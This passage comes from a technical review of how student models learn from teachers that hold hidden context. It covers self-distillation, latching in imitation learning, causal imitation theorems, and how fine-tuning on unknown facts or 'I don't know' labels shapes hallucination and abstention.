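When the student has to compute something the teacher was given, it also matters where in the answer the student copies the teacher. A teacher with the factor 83 in its prompt can name it in the first word, but a student that learns to do the same has to answer before it has done any division.

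A result from Lazaridis and colleagues fits this. They can also restrict training to tokens that the hidden context makes more probable. When the context was the paragraph about the new name, a student trained only on these tokens gave the name in half of its answers. Students trained only on tokens that the paragraph made less probable, or hardly affected, never gave it. They then applied the same rule to mathematics, with a reasoning trace for each problem in the teacher's prompt. About 90 per cent of the traces contained the answer. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 53.1 per cent to 39.2 per cent at the best checkpoint.

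They suggest that the selected tokens often revealed the answer or committed to it too early. This can't be the whole explanation, because training only on the tokens that the trace made less probable did nearly as much harm, with a best score of 42.5 per cent. Training on the tokens that the trace hardly affected gave 58.3 per cent. Several of these experiments used a single training run, so the small gain means little, but the two large drops are harder to attribute to chance.

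Self-distillation does sometimes succeed on mathematics, but the hidden solution may contribute little to the gain. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 mathematics problems, with extended reasoning turned off for both teacher and student. The student's average score on four benchmarks rose from 35.6 to 59.5 per cent when the teacher's prompt contained the correct solution, and to 67.6 per cent when it contained a solution to a different problem.

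The wrong solution contains almost nothing about the problem the student is working on. It may still change the teacher's predictions in general, for instance by making fuller arguments more likely, and this change would be similar for every problem. If so, thousands of mismatched solutions act as shared context, which the student can absorb. Shrestha and Tessier trained each version only once, and on a science dataset neither solution made much difference. The average rose from 52.8 before training to 53.3 with the right solution and 53.7 with the wrong one. Still, their results are a good reason not to treat a higher score as proof that the student learned what the solution contained.

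### Answers written from retrieved documents

A student trained on answers written from retrieved documents can sometimes learn what the documents say. Suppose a developer has an archive of 200 pages, each giving the date of a bridge in a different town. The developer trains for twenty passes on questions that name the town, and expects users to ask about the same 200 towns. Each date appears many times in training next to the name of its town, and the student can store 200 dates. It learns the archive piece by piece, as it would one long document shared by all the examples.

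A second developer has the teacher answer 100,000 questions from 100,000 different pages. The student trains on each answer once, and users will ask about other towns. The student can't work out the details of the bridge in Millbrook from what it learned about the one in Ashford. It learns which years are common, what tends to close a bridge, and how a well-informed answer sounds. When someone asks about Millbrook, the best imitation it can achieve is to average the teacher's answers over all the pages Millbrook might have. Extra passes over the same answers would lower the training loss without helping with new pages.

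The useful version of P(c | x) is the one the student could learn from its training data. If P(c | x) instead described the world as it is, I(Y;C|X) could be zero for both developers, because a town's name always determines its page. The learned distribution can concentrate on a single page for a town in the archive, but it remains spread over many for a new town. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about whether the student can recover the context before training it, by checking how many of the documents behind users' questions will also be in the training set.

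In *GATES*, Stein, Huang and Goldstein (2026) used a different document for each question. A larger model wrote the questions from a sample of mathematical text, 551 for training and 50 for testing. A single 4-billion-parameter model acted as a tutor when it had the document and as a student when it didn't. The tutor attempted each training question eight times. If at least four attempts reached the same answer, the student trained on the full reasoning behind that answer. Otherwise, it skipped the question.

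The student's accuracy on the test questions rose from 46 per cent (23 questions) to 62 per cent (31). Without the agreement check it reached 54 per cent (27), and a difference of four questions could easily be chance. On public mathematics benchmarks that involve no documents, the average score for the majority answer from eight attempts rose from 20.2 to 35.4 per cent with the check and to 32.3 per cent without it. With a single answer, the two versions scored about the same, at 40.0 and 40.3 per cent. Training on the tutor's reasoning clearly helped, but the evidence for the agreement check is weaker.

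The training included neither the test documents nor any answers written from them, so the student can't have learned their contents from it. Its gains on the public benchmarks suggest that it got better at mathematics in general. Stein and colleagues also found that it more often finished with an answer their checker could read. Because the questions were mathematical, the student may have been able to derive much of what the documents supplied, so a collection of local newspapers would be a harder test.

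The agreement check would not protect a student from private context. Stein and colleagues credit it with filtering out reasoning that depends on the document, but the tutor has the document in all eight attempts. If the document gives March 1974 as the date in the bridge example, the tutor can copy that date every time, and the answer passes the check with full agreement. Stein and colleagues also instruct the tutor not to mention the document and discard any reasoning that does, so the student gets no sign that the answer came from a source it lacks.

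Their accuracy scores also don't measure hallucination, because "I don't know" and an invented date both count as wrong. A direct test would train one student on answers from a teacher that had the relevant documents, and another on answers to the same questions from a teacher that didn't. It would then ask both students about documents neither had seen, and count false answers separately from "I don't know" answers. Experiments that fine-tune a model on facts it doesn't know give more direct evidence about hallucination, even when they involve no retrieval.

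### Memorised answers

A student can match its teacher on the training problems by memorising answers, such as 83 as a factor of 8,051, without learning to derive them. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, the more a hidden context presupposes the solution, the more likely the student is to memorise it. By the review's ranking, a complete solution is riskier than a list of criteria for a good answer.

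However, training sometimes works better with more revealing context. Penaloza and colleagues found that when their agents learned from informed scores on their own attempts, the amount of information in the hidden context was the best predictor of success. The full list of tool calls with arguments often did better than tool names or hints, including in every travel-planning result. This may be because an agent can use its tools to look up much of what those arguments contain, so part of the context is no longer private.

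In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on what students retain. They studied 15 models trained by on-policy distillation on mathematics, medical questions or programming, with a teacher that also had the reference answers. For each subject, they took 512 records (each a problem with its reference answer) from the training set and 512 that were not in it, and tested methods for telling the two groups apart. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random training record above a random unused one, so 0.5 is chance.

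The obvious test for memorisation is to measure the probability the student assigns to the reference answer. For one mathematics model the result was 0.516, so the student had probably not learned to reproduce the hidden solutions, although an average over a long solution could miss a memorised final answer.

Lu and colleagues then put the problem and its reference answer in the student's prompt and sampled eight new attempts. They removed the reference answer, computed the student's probability for each token of those attempts, and compared it with the highest probability from eight other models trained on different records. The same mathematics model gave a higher probability than all eight on only 7 per cent of tokens, but those tokens carried most of the signal. This method averaged 0.875 across the 15 models, compared with 0.614 for the best existing method on each model.

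Training therefore leaves a trace of individual records, which a general improvement in skill would not explain. The trace need not come from the hidden answer, because the student also practised on the problem. The method never tests whether the student can produce the answer alone, because the reference answer is in the prompt when the student writes its attempts. Changing the numbers in a training problem would be a more direct test. If the new problem asked for the smaller prime factor of 8,633, a student that had only stored the old answer, 83, might repeat it, while one that had learned to divide would find 89.

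## How a student takes its own guesses as evidence

A student that can discover the hidden context partway through its answer should be able to correct itself, but by then it has usually written something. Suppose the student in the bridge example writes "1974" and only then finds a clue to the real date. In the teacher's answers, the year was strong evidence of what was on the page. With the probabilities given earlier, 97 per cent of the answers containing 1974 came from a page that also contained it. The student learned from those answers, so it treats its own "1974" as equally strong evidence, even though it guessed the year and is right only a quarter of the time.

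Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. It can lead to latching, in which a student keeps repeating an early action because that action looks like the choice of someone who knew the context. Swamy and colleagues note that engineers had already seen latching in self-driving cars, which repeated their last steering, braking or acceleration command. This happened when the engineers gave the student a history of its observations and actions, the standard remedy for missing information.

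### Seeing an action and choosing one

Ortega and colleagues explain the error with two closed boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, without the prize's location, learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize. These are good predictions about the expert, but if the model then picks a box itself, it picks at random and still predicts a prize with certainty, when the correct probability is one half.

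The model conditions on its choice, meaning it treats the choice as evidence about everything connected with it, including its causes. It should treat the choice as an intervention, which has effects but is no evidence about what came before it. If a neighbour who always checks the forecast leaves home with an umbrella, that is evidence of rain. If the neighbour had picked up the umbrella without checking, it would still keep them dry, but it would be no evidence about the weather. The usual notation for an intervention is do(a), and in the box example P(c | do(a)) = P(c).

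Over many steps, the difference comes down to one factor in Bayes' rule. Write $s_i$ for what the student observes before step i, $a_i$ for the action at that step, and $h_t$ for the history up to step t. Swamy and colleagues derive two posteriors, or updated probabilities, for a context c that stays fixed throughout:

$$p_{\text{off}}(c\mid h_t)\propto p(c)\prod_{i<t} q(a_i\mid s_i,c)\;P(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,c)$$

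$$p_{\text{on}}(c\mid h_t)\propto p(c)\prod_{i<t} P(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,c)$$

Both posteriors include the probability of each observation given the context, but only the off-policy posterior includes q, the probability that the informed teacher would have taken each action. Including q is correct if the teacher took the actions but a mistake if the student did.

In either case, the student acts by averaging the teacher's choices over the contexts, weighted by the posterior:

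$$\pi(a_t\mid h_t)=\sum_c p(c\mid h_t)\,q(a_t\mid s_t,c)$$

At the first step there is no history, so the student's policy is the averaged teacher described earlier. After that, a cloned student uses the off-policy posterior, because the teacher produced every history in its training data.

### Five arms and a misleading signal

Swamy and colleagues test this on a bandit problem from Ortega and colleagues. One of five arms is correct for the whole episode. Each pull gives a positive signal if the arm is correct and a negative one if it isn't, but some signals are flipped. The teacher knows the correct arm and usually pulls it. The student sees the history of pulls and signals.

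Suppose the teacher errs 10 per cent of the time, choosing each of the four wrong arms with probability 0.025, and 30 per cent of signals are flipped. The student pulls arm 3 at random and gets a negative signal, which has probability 0.3 if arm 3 is correct and 0.7 if another arm is. A student that doesn't count its own pull as evidence gives arm 3 a probability of 0.3/(0.3 + 4 × 0.7), or about 10 per cent, of being correct. The cloned student also multiplies by the teacher's probability of pulling arm 3 in each case, which gives 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for arm 3 and 0.025 × 0.7 = 0.0175 for each other arm. It therefore gives arm 3 a probability of 0.27/(0.27 + 4 × 0.0175), or about 79 per cent.

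| Negative signals from arm 3 | Cloned student's probability for arm 3 | Probability if the student ignores its own pulls as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 79% | 10% |
| 2 | 98% | 4% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 2% |

The cloned student becomes more likely to pull arm 3 each time the arm fails. After the first negative signal, it pulls arm 3 again with probability 0.72, compared with 0.11 for the other student.

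Each pull of arm 3 multiplies the cloned student's odds of arm 3 against any other arm by 0.9/0.025 = 36. A negative signal divides them by (1 − e)/e, where e is the share of flipped signals, which here gives 0.7/0.3 = 2.3. The signal outweighs the pull only if (1 − e)/e is more than 36, so e has to be below 1/37, or 2.7 per cent. A student that has settled on a wrong arm tends to drift away from it if e is below this threshold, and becomes ever more certain of it if e is above.

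Swamy and colleagues found such sharp boundaries, which they call phase transitions. They varied both error rates, ran 100 trials at each setting, and checked whether the student made more mistakes than the teacher after 2,000 steps. The on-policy student matched the teacher unless exactly half the signals were flipped, which makes them uninformative. The off-policy student could go from matching the teacher to failing after a small change in either error rate. In one setting where it failed, it chose an arm at random and kept pulling it, so it was right in about one episode in five.

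A less reliable teacher made cloning work over a wider range of signal errors. Its actions reveal less about the context, so the student infers less from its own actions. If the teacher erred 40 per cent of the time, each pull would multiply the odds by only 6, and the cloned student could escape a wrong guess with up to 14 per cent of signals flipped. If the teacher never erred, a single pull would make the cloned student certain, and no number of noisy signals could change its belief.

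Ortega and colleagues ran a smaller version in which the teacher chose the best arm 60 per cent of the time. That arm paid out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. When the student conditioned on its own pulls, it settled on a wrong arm within 20 rounds in two of three runs. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs. The students in both bandit experiments applied the formulas directly, so the results describe ideal imitators. A trained network might settle on a wrong arm more or less often.

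Latching can also be better than wandering at random. In the lighthouse corridor described earlier, a student trained on recordings of the teacher's walks would take one random step and then keep going the same way. Half the time this leads straight to the goal. Otherwise the student reaches an empty end, where no recording shows what to do because the teacher never went there.

### Letting the student act during training

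The remedy in both papers is on-policy training, and its best-known form in robotics is DAgger (dataset aggregation). In each round, the student attempts the task, the teacher labels every situation the student reached with the action the teacher would have taken, and the student trains on these examples together with the earlier ones.

This works because the student's actions depend only on the history, so for any given history it is equally likely to pull arm 3 whichever arm is correct. Its action probabilities therefore cancel in Bayes' rule, leaving the on-policy posterior. Ortega and colleagues prove the result for a similar scheme called counterfactual teaching, in which the loss depends on the probability the student gave to the teacher's action, whatever the student did. Before each pull, the trained student in effect draws a guess at the correct arm from the posterior given the signals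 so far, a strategy called Thompson sampling.

DAgger's inventors designed it to address a different problem, the compounding errors of off-policy training. Ortega and colleagues note that this problem, and with it DAgger's advantage over cloning, shrinks as the student gets better at predicting the teacher's actions. Self-delusion remains no matter how much data the student has or how flexible it is.

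On-policy training can also do better for reasons unrelated to hidden context. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider a student that could copy its teacher exactly but learns from a version of the teacher that makes random errors. To match the error-free teacher from recordings alone, the student may need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the length of the task. With on-policy feedback, the number grows only polynomially. If the teacher makes no such errors, cloning is as good as any method. A comparison in which on-policy training beats supervised fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of self-delusion unless it also varies the information given to the teacher.

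Recordings can't simply replace a live teacher. Suppose the teacher in a recording starts by pulling arm 2, but the student pulls arm 3. The rest of the recording no longer applies, because it shows what followed arm 2. Switching to a recording that starts with arm 3 doesn't help, since the correct arm may be different in that episode. Ortega and colleagues stress that this problem remains even if the data contains every possible sequence. They leave learning from recordings as an open problem that requires assumptions about the hidden context.

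Swamy and colleagues also trained neural networks to control two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. Each robot has to run at a target speed that changes each episode. The teacher receives the target speed. The HalfCheetah student is told only whether it is running above or below that speed, and the Ant student receives the target after 200 steps. Both cloning and DAgger started from 25 recordings of the teacher, and the researchers trained students using each method with and without a history of the last five states and four actions.

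Adding the history lowered the cloned students' rewards. It caused no sharp drop for the DAgger students and eventually made them better at predicting the teacher's actions. When the Ant student's target appeared at step 200, every method's prediction error fell, but the on-policy methods improved most.

DAgger also had more data. Its students trained on 180 additional runs of HalfCheetah and 225 of Ant, all with the teacher's corrections. A network with more inputs overfits more easily on 25 recordings, which could explain part of why cloning did worse with history. The results fit the theory, but a cloned student with as many recordings would have been a better comparison.

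### When early mistakes stop mattering

Even an on-policy student has to guess at first, so its total score will usually fall short of the teacher's. Swamy and colleagues therefore look at reward per step, and define the average imitation gap over T steps as

$$\text{AIG}(\pi,T)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{teacher}}\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t,c)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t,c)\Big]$$

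If a bandit student loses 20 points before it finds the correct arm and none afterwards, its average gap per step is 0.2 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 2,000, and it approaches zero as the number of steps T grows.

They call a problem asymptotically realizable if a long enough history lets the student act as the teacher would. This requires, first, that the history eventually reveal everything about c that matters for comparing the student with the teacher, no matter which policy produced the history. Second, the student must have an available policy that uses this information. Assuming the first condition, they prove a limit on the average gap for each of three kinds of training.

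| Training | What it requires | Long-run average gap is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections on the student's own histories (DAgger) | A teacher that can be queried | $H\,\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)$ |
| Matching the teacher's rewards by trial in the environment | An environment to act in | $\epsilon_{\text{rew}}(\infty)$ |
| Cloning | Recordings only | $\sum_t\big(\epsilon_{\text{off}}(t)+\delta_{\text{off}}(t)\big)$ |

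The errors marked ∞ remain late in a long episode. DAgger's error measures how far the student's choices are from the teacher's on the student's own histories. H is the most reward the teacher can lose in recovering from one wrong action. Reward matching compares the two policies on a set of possible reward functions. If the late errors go to zero and H stays bounded, the average gap also goes to zero, however badly the student began.

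The upper bound for cloning adds up the errors from every step, including the first. Here ε_off(t) is the student's error at step t on the teacher's histories, and δ_off(t) measures how much a history of that length leaves hidden. Since each reward lies between −1 and 1, the average gap cannot exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative when the sum is larger than 2. Cloning may still succeed, as it did in parts of the bandit experiment.

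To show how much early errors can matter, Swamy and colleagues describe a student that steps off a cliff at step t with probability 1/(t + 1) if it hasn't already fallen. Its error rate falls to zero, but its chance of still being on the cliff after 99 steps is one in 100, and after a fall it gets no more reward. This example has no hidden context, so the failure comes entirely from a mistake the student can't undo. The DAgger limit isn't reassuring here either, because the teacher can't climb back up and H therefore grows with the length of the episode.

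### Why imitation can also be impossible

Earlier theorems seem to rule this success out. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) studies drivers filmed from above by drones. The footage records the cars' speeds and positions but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver uses. The light is an unobserved confounder, a hidden cause of both the driver's action and the reward. In a simplified version where every variable is 0 or 1, the driver always earns a reward of 1. The light is equally likely to be on or off whatever the footage records, so a student that clones the driver from the footage averages 0.5.

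Zhang and colleagues give an exact test for when imitation must work. The test uses a causal diagram, which has arrows from causes to effects, to check whether the student can observe variables that account for every link between the teacher's action and the reward, apart from the action's own effect. If the student can observe them, it matches the teacher by copying how the teacher's actions depend on those variables. If it can't, no method matches the teacher in every environment that fits the diagram.

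*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the test to several actions in a row. In one example, a human driver hears car horns that a self-driving car can't. The car can still match the driver if its cameras show all the surrounding traffic, because the horns depend only on that traffic. Without the side camera, the car again scores 0.5 against the driver's 1.

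When there are several actions, the student can use information that arrives later to make up for an early guess. Kumor and colleagues' test works backwards from the last action. Each action passes if the student's observations account for it as before, or if the student's later actions make it irrelevant to the reward. In an example that fails their test, the teacher's first action copies a hidden coin, and before the second action the student learns only whether that coin matches another hidden coin. The teacher always earns a reward of 1, but the student can't do better than 0.5.

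In simulations, they drew 10,000 random environments for each of several diagrams. Where useful information arrived between two actions, the average reward of a student restricted to the variables their method selected differed from the teacher's by 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.26 for a student that used everything it could observe. Both gaps are small because random environments are rarely as unfavorable as the constructed ones, but cloning from more inputs again gave a worse student.

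These results are compatible with those of Swamy and colleagues because they set different standards for the student. The impossibility theorems require the student to match the teacher's performance in every environment that fits the diagram. The bandit student can't, since its first pull is right 20 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the teacher's. Swamy and colleagues require only that this loss become negligible over a long episode, and they study contexts that stay fixed and keep affecting what the student observes. A context that changed at every step and left no later trace would give the student no evidence to accumulate. Zhang and colleagues also show that the probabilities in the recordings can sometimes identify a matching policy even when the diagram gives no guarantee.

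Shao and colleagues prove a more general bound for students that have only recordings. They allow the hidden context to change during an episode and add noise that neither side observes:

$$J_{\text{teacher}}-J_{\text{student}}\le T^2\big(c_\varepsilon\,\varepsilon\,\nu+2\delta\big)$$

Here J is total reward, ε is the student's training error, and δ is an upper bound on how much of the teacher's private knowledge the history fails to reveal. $c_\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the noise disturbs behaviour, and ν grows as the noise lasts longer and becomes harder to separate from the teacher's intentions. The bound assumes that the teacher's policy is deterministic, that the noise is added to its actions, and that noise k steps apart is independent. These assumptions let Shao and colleagues avoid the impossibility results and identify the best prediction of the teacher's action from the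 history, but not the hidden context itself.

Without the noise, the bound covers the setting of Swamy and colleagues, and the δ term disappears if the history reveals everything. The factor T² makes the bound weak for long tasks. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the total gap can't exceed 2T, so even with perfect training the bound is useful only when δ is below 1/T, which is 0.002 for an episode of 500 steps.

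Their method did much better than the bound requires. In a simulation of airline pricing, it learned from 40 recordings of 500 steps each and came closest to the expert among the methods they compared. Its advantage over a method that ignored the hidden context almost disappeared when the noise lasted 20 steps, because history that old reveals little about the current season. Recordings can be enough in some environments, but a developer needs to know a good deal about the environment before relying on them.

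### Reading one's own tokens

A language model's actions are the tokens it generates, which it also takes as input. Ortega and colleagues apply their argument to this case. The hidden context can be anything the original writers knew or felt that the text doesn't record. If a user supplies the first and third words and the model supplies the second, the model should treat the second as an intervention when it predicts the fourth, but ordinary next-word prediction conditions on all three as evidence.

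They conclude that a language model that doesn't distinguish its own words from other people's will mistake its own guesses for evidence. They illustrate this with an invented conversation in which a fast-food assistant offers cheeseburgers, accepts the correction that the menu has tacos, and then offers cheeseburgers again. They did not test a language model, and they expect little harm when the other text already determines the hidden context. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) makes a similar argument, using the example of a model that names Maxwell as an author and then receives that claim as input.

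In principle, the model could learn to treat words it chose differently from words it read, since chat formats already mark which turns belong to the user and which to the model. But supervised fine-tuning fills the model's turns with the words of a teacher that had the privileged context. The student learns that text in those turns comes from an informed writer, so the turn labels don't stop it from taking its own guesses as evidence.

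Experiments show that models give a lot of weight to their own text. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) took partial reasoning from a model choosing moves on a grid and added a sentence asserting, without new evidence, that the model's second choice was correct. In the 201 cases analysed, the model switched its preferred move every time when it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 per cent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. The result also suggests that a model can abandon an early choice if something in its reasoning prompts it to.

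A model's earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning and found that models could sustain a task for longer when they saw fewer of their earlier turns. Asking them to check their work didn't fully fix the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), work by Sinha and colleagues on a running-sum task found self-conditioning regardless of model size, but not when the model reasoned before answering.

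The effect resembles latching, and the two may be related, since a history full of errors is evidence of a careless author. But a running sum has no hidden context, and these experiments didn't compare informed with uninformed teachers, so they can't show that training on privileged answers causes the effect. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) argues that post-trained models recognise and react to their own generations. If so, they have part of what they would need to discount their own guesses.

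The guarantees for on-policy students are harder to carry over, especially to a single answer. The bandit student gets a signal after every pull, but a model that answers the bridge question in one go gets no new information between its first token and its last. Each of the four years should therefore still have a probability of 25 per cent when it finishes. On-policy training might stop the model from treating "1974" as evidence, but it can't supply the date. The guarantees also depend on mistakes being easy to undo and small compared with a long episode. A wrong pull wastes one step in 2,000, whereas a wrong year can make the whole answer useless to someone who acts on it.

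A model that searches an archive or talks with a user over many turns is closer to the bandit student, because it gets new evidence and has time to use it. Reasoning before the final answer also makes mistakes easier to undo. If the context is derivable, reasoning can itself provide the feedback. For example, a model that guesses that 79 is a factor of 8,051 can do the division and find a remainder.

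## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

A person who writes example answers from memory also has privileged context, although no prompt contains it. Suppose a developer hires a retired engineer to write answers about bridges. The engineer writes that Tower Bridge opened in 1894, which the model learned in pretraining (its initial training on a large body of text). The engineer also writes that the old bridge in Millbrook closed in 1974, which was not in the pretraining data. Both answers are true, and they look the same in the fine-tuning data. The closing date is an unknown fact, which is a fact the model could not state before fine-tuning.

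### Schulman's argument

In April 2023, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued in a talk at Berkeley that answers like the one about Millbrook teach a model to make things up. According to The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that turns those facts into answers. If the data pairs "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with "Sci-Fi", and the model already knows that fact, it learns to report what it knows. If the data includes a question asking for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the model has no information about the film, it learns to produce a name without knowing one. The people who write the answers usually can't tell whether the model knows the facts in them.

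Goldberg (2023) makes the same argument in more detail in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. A model that doesn't know the answer to a training question may memorise that answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. If it generalises instead, it learns to make up answers.

The opposite mistake is to teach a model to withhold what it knows. Goldberg expects both mistakes when developers fine-tune one model on another's answers, because the two models know different facts. The student would learn to invent answers when only the teacher knows the fact, and to say "I don't know" when only the student knows it. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions but would also hallucinate more.

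The following month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues published a study of such models, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT. On benchmarks, however, the models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT on tasks that the training data did not cover heavily. They had picked up ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy. This is consistent with Schulman's prediction but does not confirm it, because a weaker model would score lower on factual questions even if imitation had not made it more inclined to guess.

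One reader of Goldberg's post objected that InstructGPT, which Schulman helped develop, hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning than either before it or after the reinforcement learning that followed. But those figures come from tasks such as summarising a text in the prompt, while Schulman's argument concerns questions answered from memory. Another reader argued that fine-tuning all of a model's weights can add the missing fact, so that the model would be right to answer "Solo" next time. That may be true for the film, but the argument is about how the model will respond to questions that were not in the fine-tuning data.

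### A default answer for unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a mechanism for this and test it. When a question is familiar, the pretrained model already has useful associations between the question and its answer. Fine-tuning can build on them to make the right answer more probable, and the loss falls. When a question is unfamiliar, those associations are mostly missing, so the model can't use its knowledge to lower the loss. It can still lower the loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions are usually like. The best it can do without using the content of the question is

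$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, and $s_i$ is the target answer or reward function that the model trains on for question $x_i$. Kang and colleagues call $P_{\text{unf}}$ an intelligent "blind guess". In supervised fine-tuning, it is the frequency of each answer among the unfamiliar examples. This is the averaged teacher again, but averaged only over questions that the model finds unfamiliar. They hypothesize that the model falls back on $P_{\text{unf}}$ whenever a new question is also unfamiliar.

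To test this, they fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on two datasets, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and TriviaQA (short factual questions). Before fine-tuning, they measured how unfamiliar each question was by giving it to the pretrained model after a few solved examples. For MMLU, they used the negative log probability of the correct letter. For TriviaQA, they sampled 12 answers and counted the wrong ones. They then changed the labels on unfamiliar training examples, kept the other training details fixed, and tested each model on new questions from the same dataset.

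On MMLU, they first fine-tuned a model on labels in which all four letters were equally common. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model's probability for each letter came to one quarter. They then fine-tuned a new model with half of the unfamiliar examples labelled B and half labelled C. It still favoured the right letter on familiar questions, but on unfamiliar ones it moved towards 50 per cent each for B and C, even when the right answer was A or D.

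On TriviaQA, they varied which training examples had the label "I don't know".

| Examples labelled "I don't know" | Familiar test questions | Unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mostly correct answers | More and more wrong answers |
| The unfamiliar ones | Mostly correct answers | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same number, but not selected by familiarity | A mixture of answers and "I don't know" | A similar mixture |

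The last row shows that the number of "I don't know" labels doesn't explain the improvement. To teach a model when to abstain, the labels must be attached to questions it can't answer.

Schulman and Goldberg both suggested reinforcement learning as a remedy, because it scores the model's own answers. Kang and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the scores. They gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, and varied the score for abstaining. If abstaining also scores −3, picking one of four letters at random is better, because it averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75. The model trained with these scores guessed more as questions became less familiar. If abstaining scores 0, answering is better than abstaining only when the model is right more than 60 per cent of the time, and the model trained this way abstained more as questions became less familiar.

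These experiments show that labels and rewards can determine what a model does when it does not know the answer. The experiments used one fairly small model from 2023, and the test questions resembled the training questions. Kang and colleagues note that their account fits entirely unfamiliar questions best, and that many real questions are partly familiar.

### Longer answers

A biography of a minor politician may contain ten facts that the model knows and ten that it doesn't. Replacing the whole biography with "I don't know" would discard the ten known facts, and paying someone to write a version with only those facts is expensive. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such a version, but it does need a score for every attempt, which developers often get from a reward model, a second model trained to rate answers.

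A reward model also has a default for answers to unfamiliar questions, which depends on its training data. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct. Half the answers in the familiar training examples were right, while those in the unfamiliar examples were either all right or all wrong. The reward models learned to give unfamiliar answers the same rating they had seen in training, whether or not it was accurate. Kang and colleagues expected overrating answers to do more harm than underrating them, because it rewards the student for adding false details.

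Their solution is a "conservative" reward model, which gives low scores to claims it can't assess. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the task, sample answers from it, and label the answers with an automatic fact-checker. They then train the reward model on the labeled answers, starting from the same pretrained model. Subjects that are unfamiliar to the reward model were also unfamiliar to the model that wrote the answers, so most answers on those subjects contain errors and get low scores. For comparison, they train a standard reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, which may be right about things that Llama 2 doesn't know.

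They tested this on biographies and on plots of books and films. The fact-checker, FActScore, compares each claim with retrieved sources. The reward was 2 points for a true claim and −3 for a false one.

| Training | True claims in biographies | True claims in plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

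The model trained with the conservative reward model stated at least as many true facts as the supervised model and far fewer false ones, so the gain didn't come simply from writing less. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the supervised model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy, while the other model called it a series of short films featuring puppets. But FActScore both labelled the reward model's training data and scored the final answers, so some of the improvement may come from learning what FActScore counts as true.

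### Labels that fit one model

The label "I don't know" is correct only for models that don't know the answer. The engineer's answer about Millbrook is true for every model, but a developer who wants to replace it with "I don't know" where that label applies has to find out what each model knows. *R-Tuning* (2023) identifies the questions in the fine-tuning data that lie beyond the model's knowledge, then trains the model to decline them and answer the rest.

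In the first step described in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024), the model answers each question once and the developer checks whether it is right. A single attempt is a weak test of whether the model knows the answer. If a model knows only that a bridge closed in one of four equally likely years, it will name the right one a quarter of the time, and the developer will record that it knows the answer. It may also miss a question that it usually gets right. More attempts reduce both errors, but the developer must then choose the share of correct attempts below which the answer is replaced with "I don't know".

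Even careful labelling can make a model refuse questions that it could answer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* reports significant over-refusal after this kind of training and gives two causes. First, questions with similar internal representations can have different labels. For example, a model may know when one bridge over a river opened but not when the next one did. If it represents the two questions in almost the same way, learning to decline one will make it more likely to decline the other. Second, fine-tuning changes what the model knows. The model may learn an answer partway through training while the question is still labelled "I don't know", and further training on that label then teaches it to withhold a fact it knows.

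Retrieval complicates the labels further. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies the same kind of training to models that answer using retrieved documents. Each target is an answer or a refusal, depending on what the combined system knows. A model that can't date the Millbrook bridge by itself should answer if the search returns the right page and decline if it returns nothing useful. Replacing the search tool could therefore make the labels wrong, even if the model stays the same.

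Reinforcement learning can avoid fixed labels, because the score depends on what the model answers at that point in training. If the model learns a fact halfway through, answering correctly starts to score higher than abstaining. Goldberg noted that if a model never says "I don't know", the developer has no abstentions to reward. He suggested starting with some supervised examples of abstention, then giving high scores for right answers, fairly low ones for abstaining and strongly negative ones for errors. He also warned that these scores would be hard to get right.

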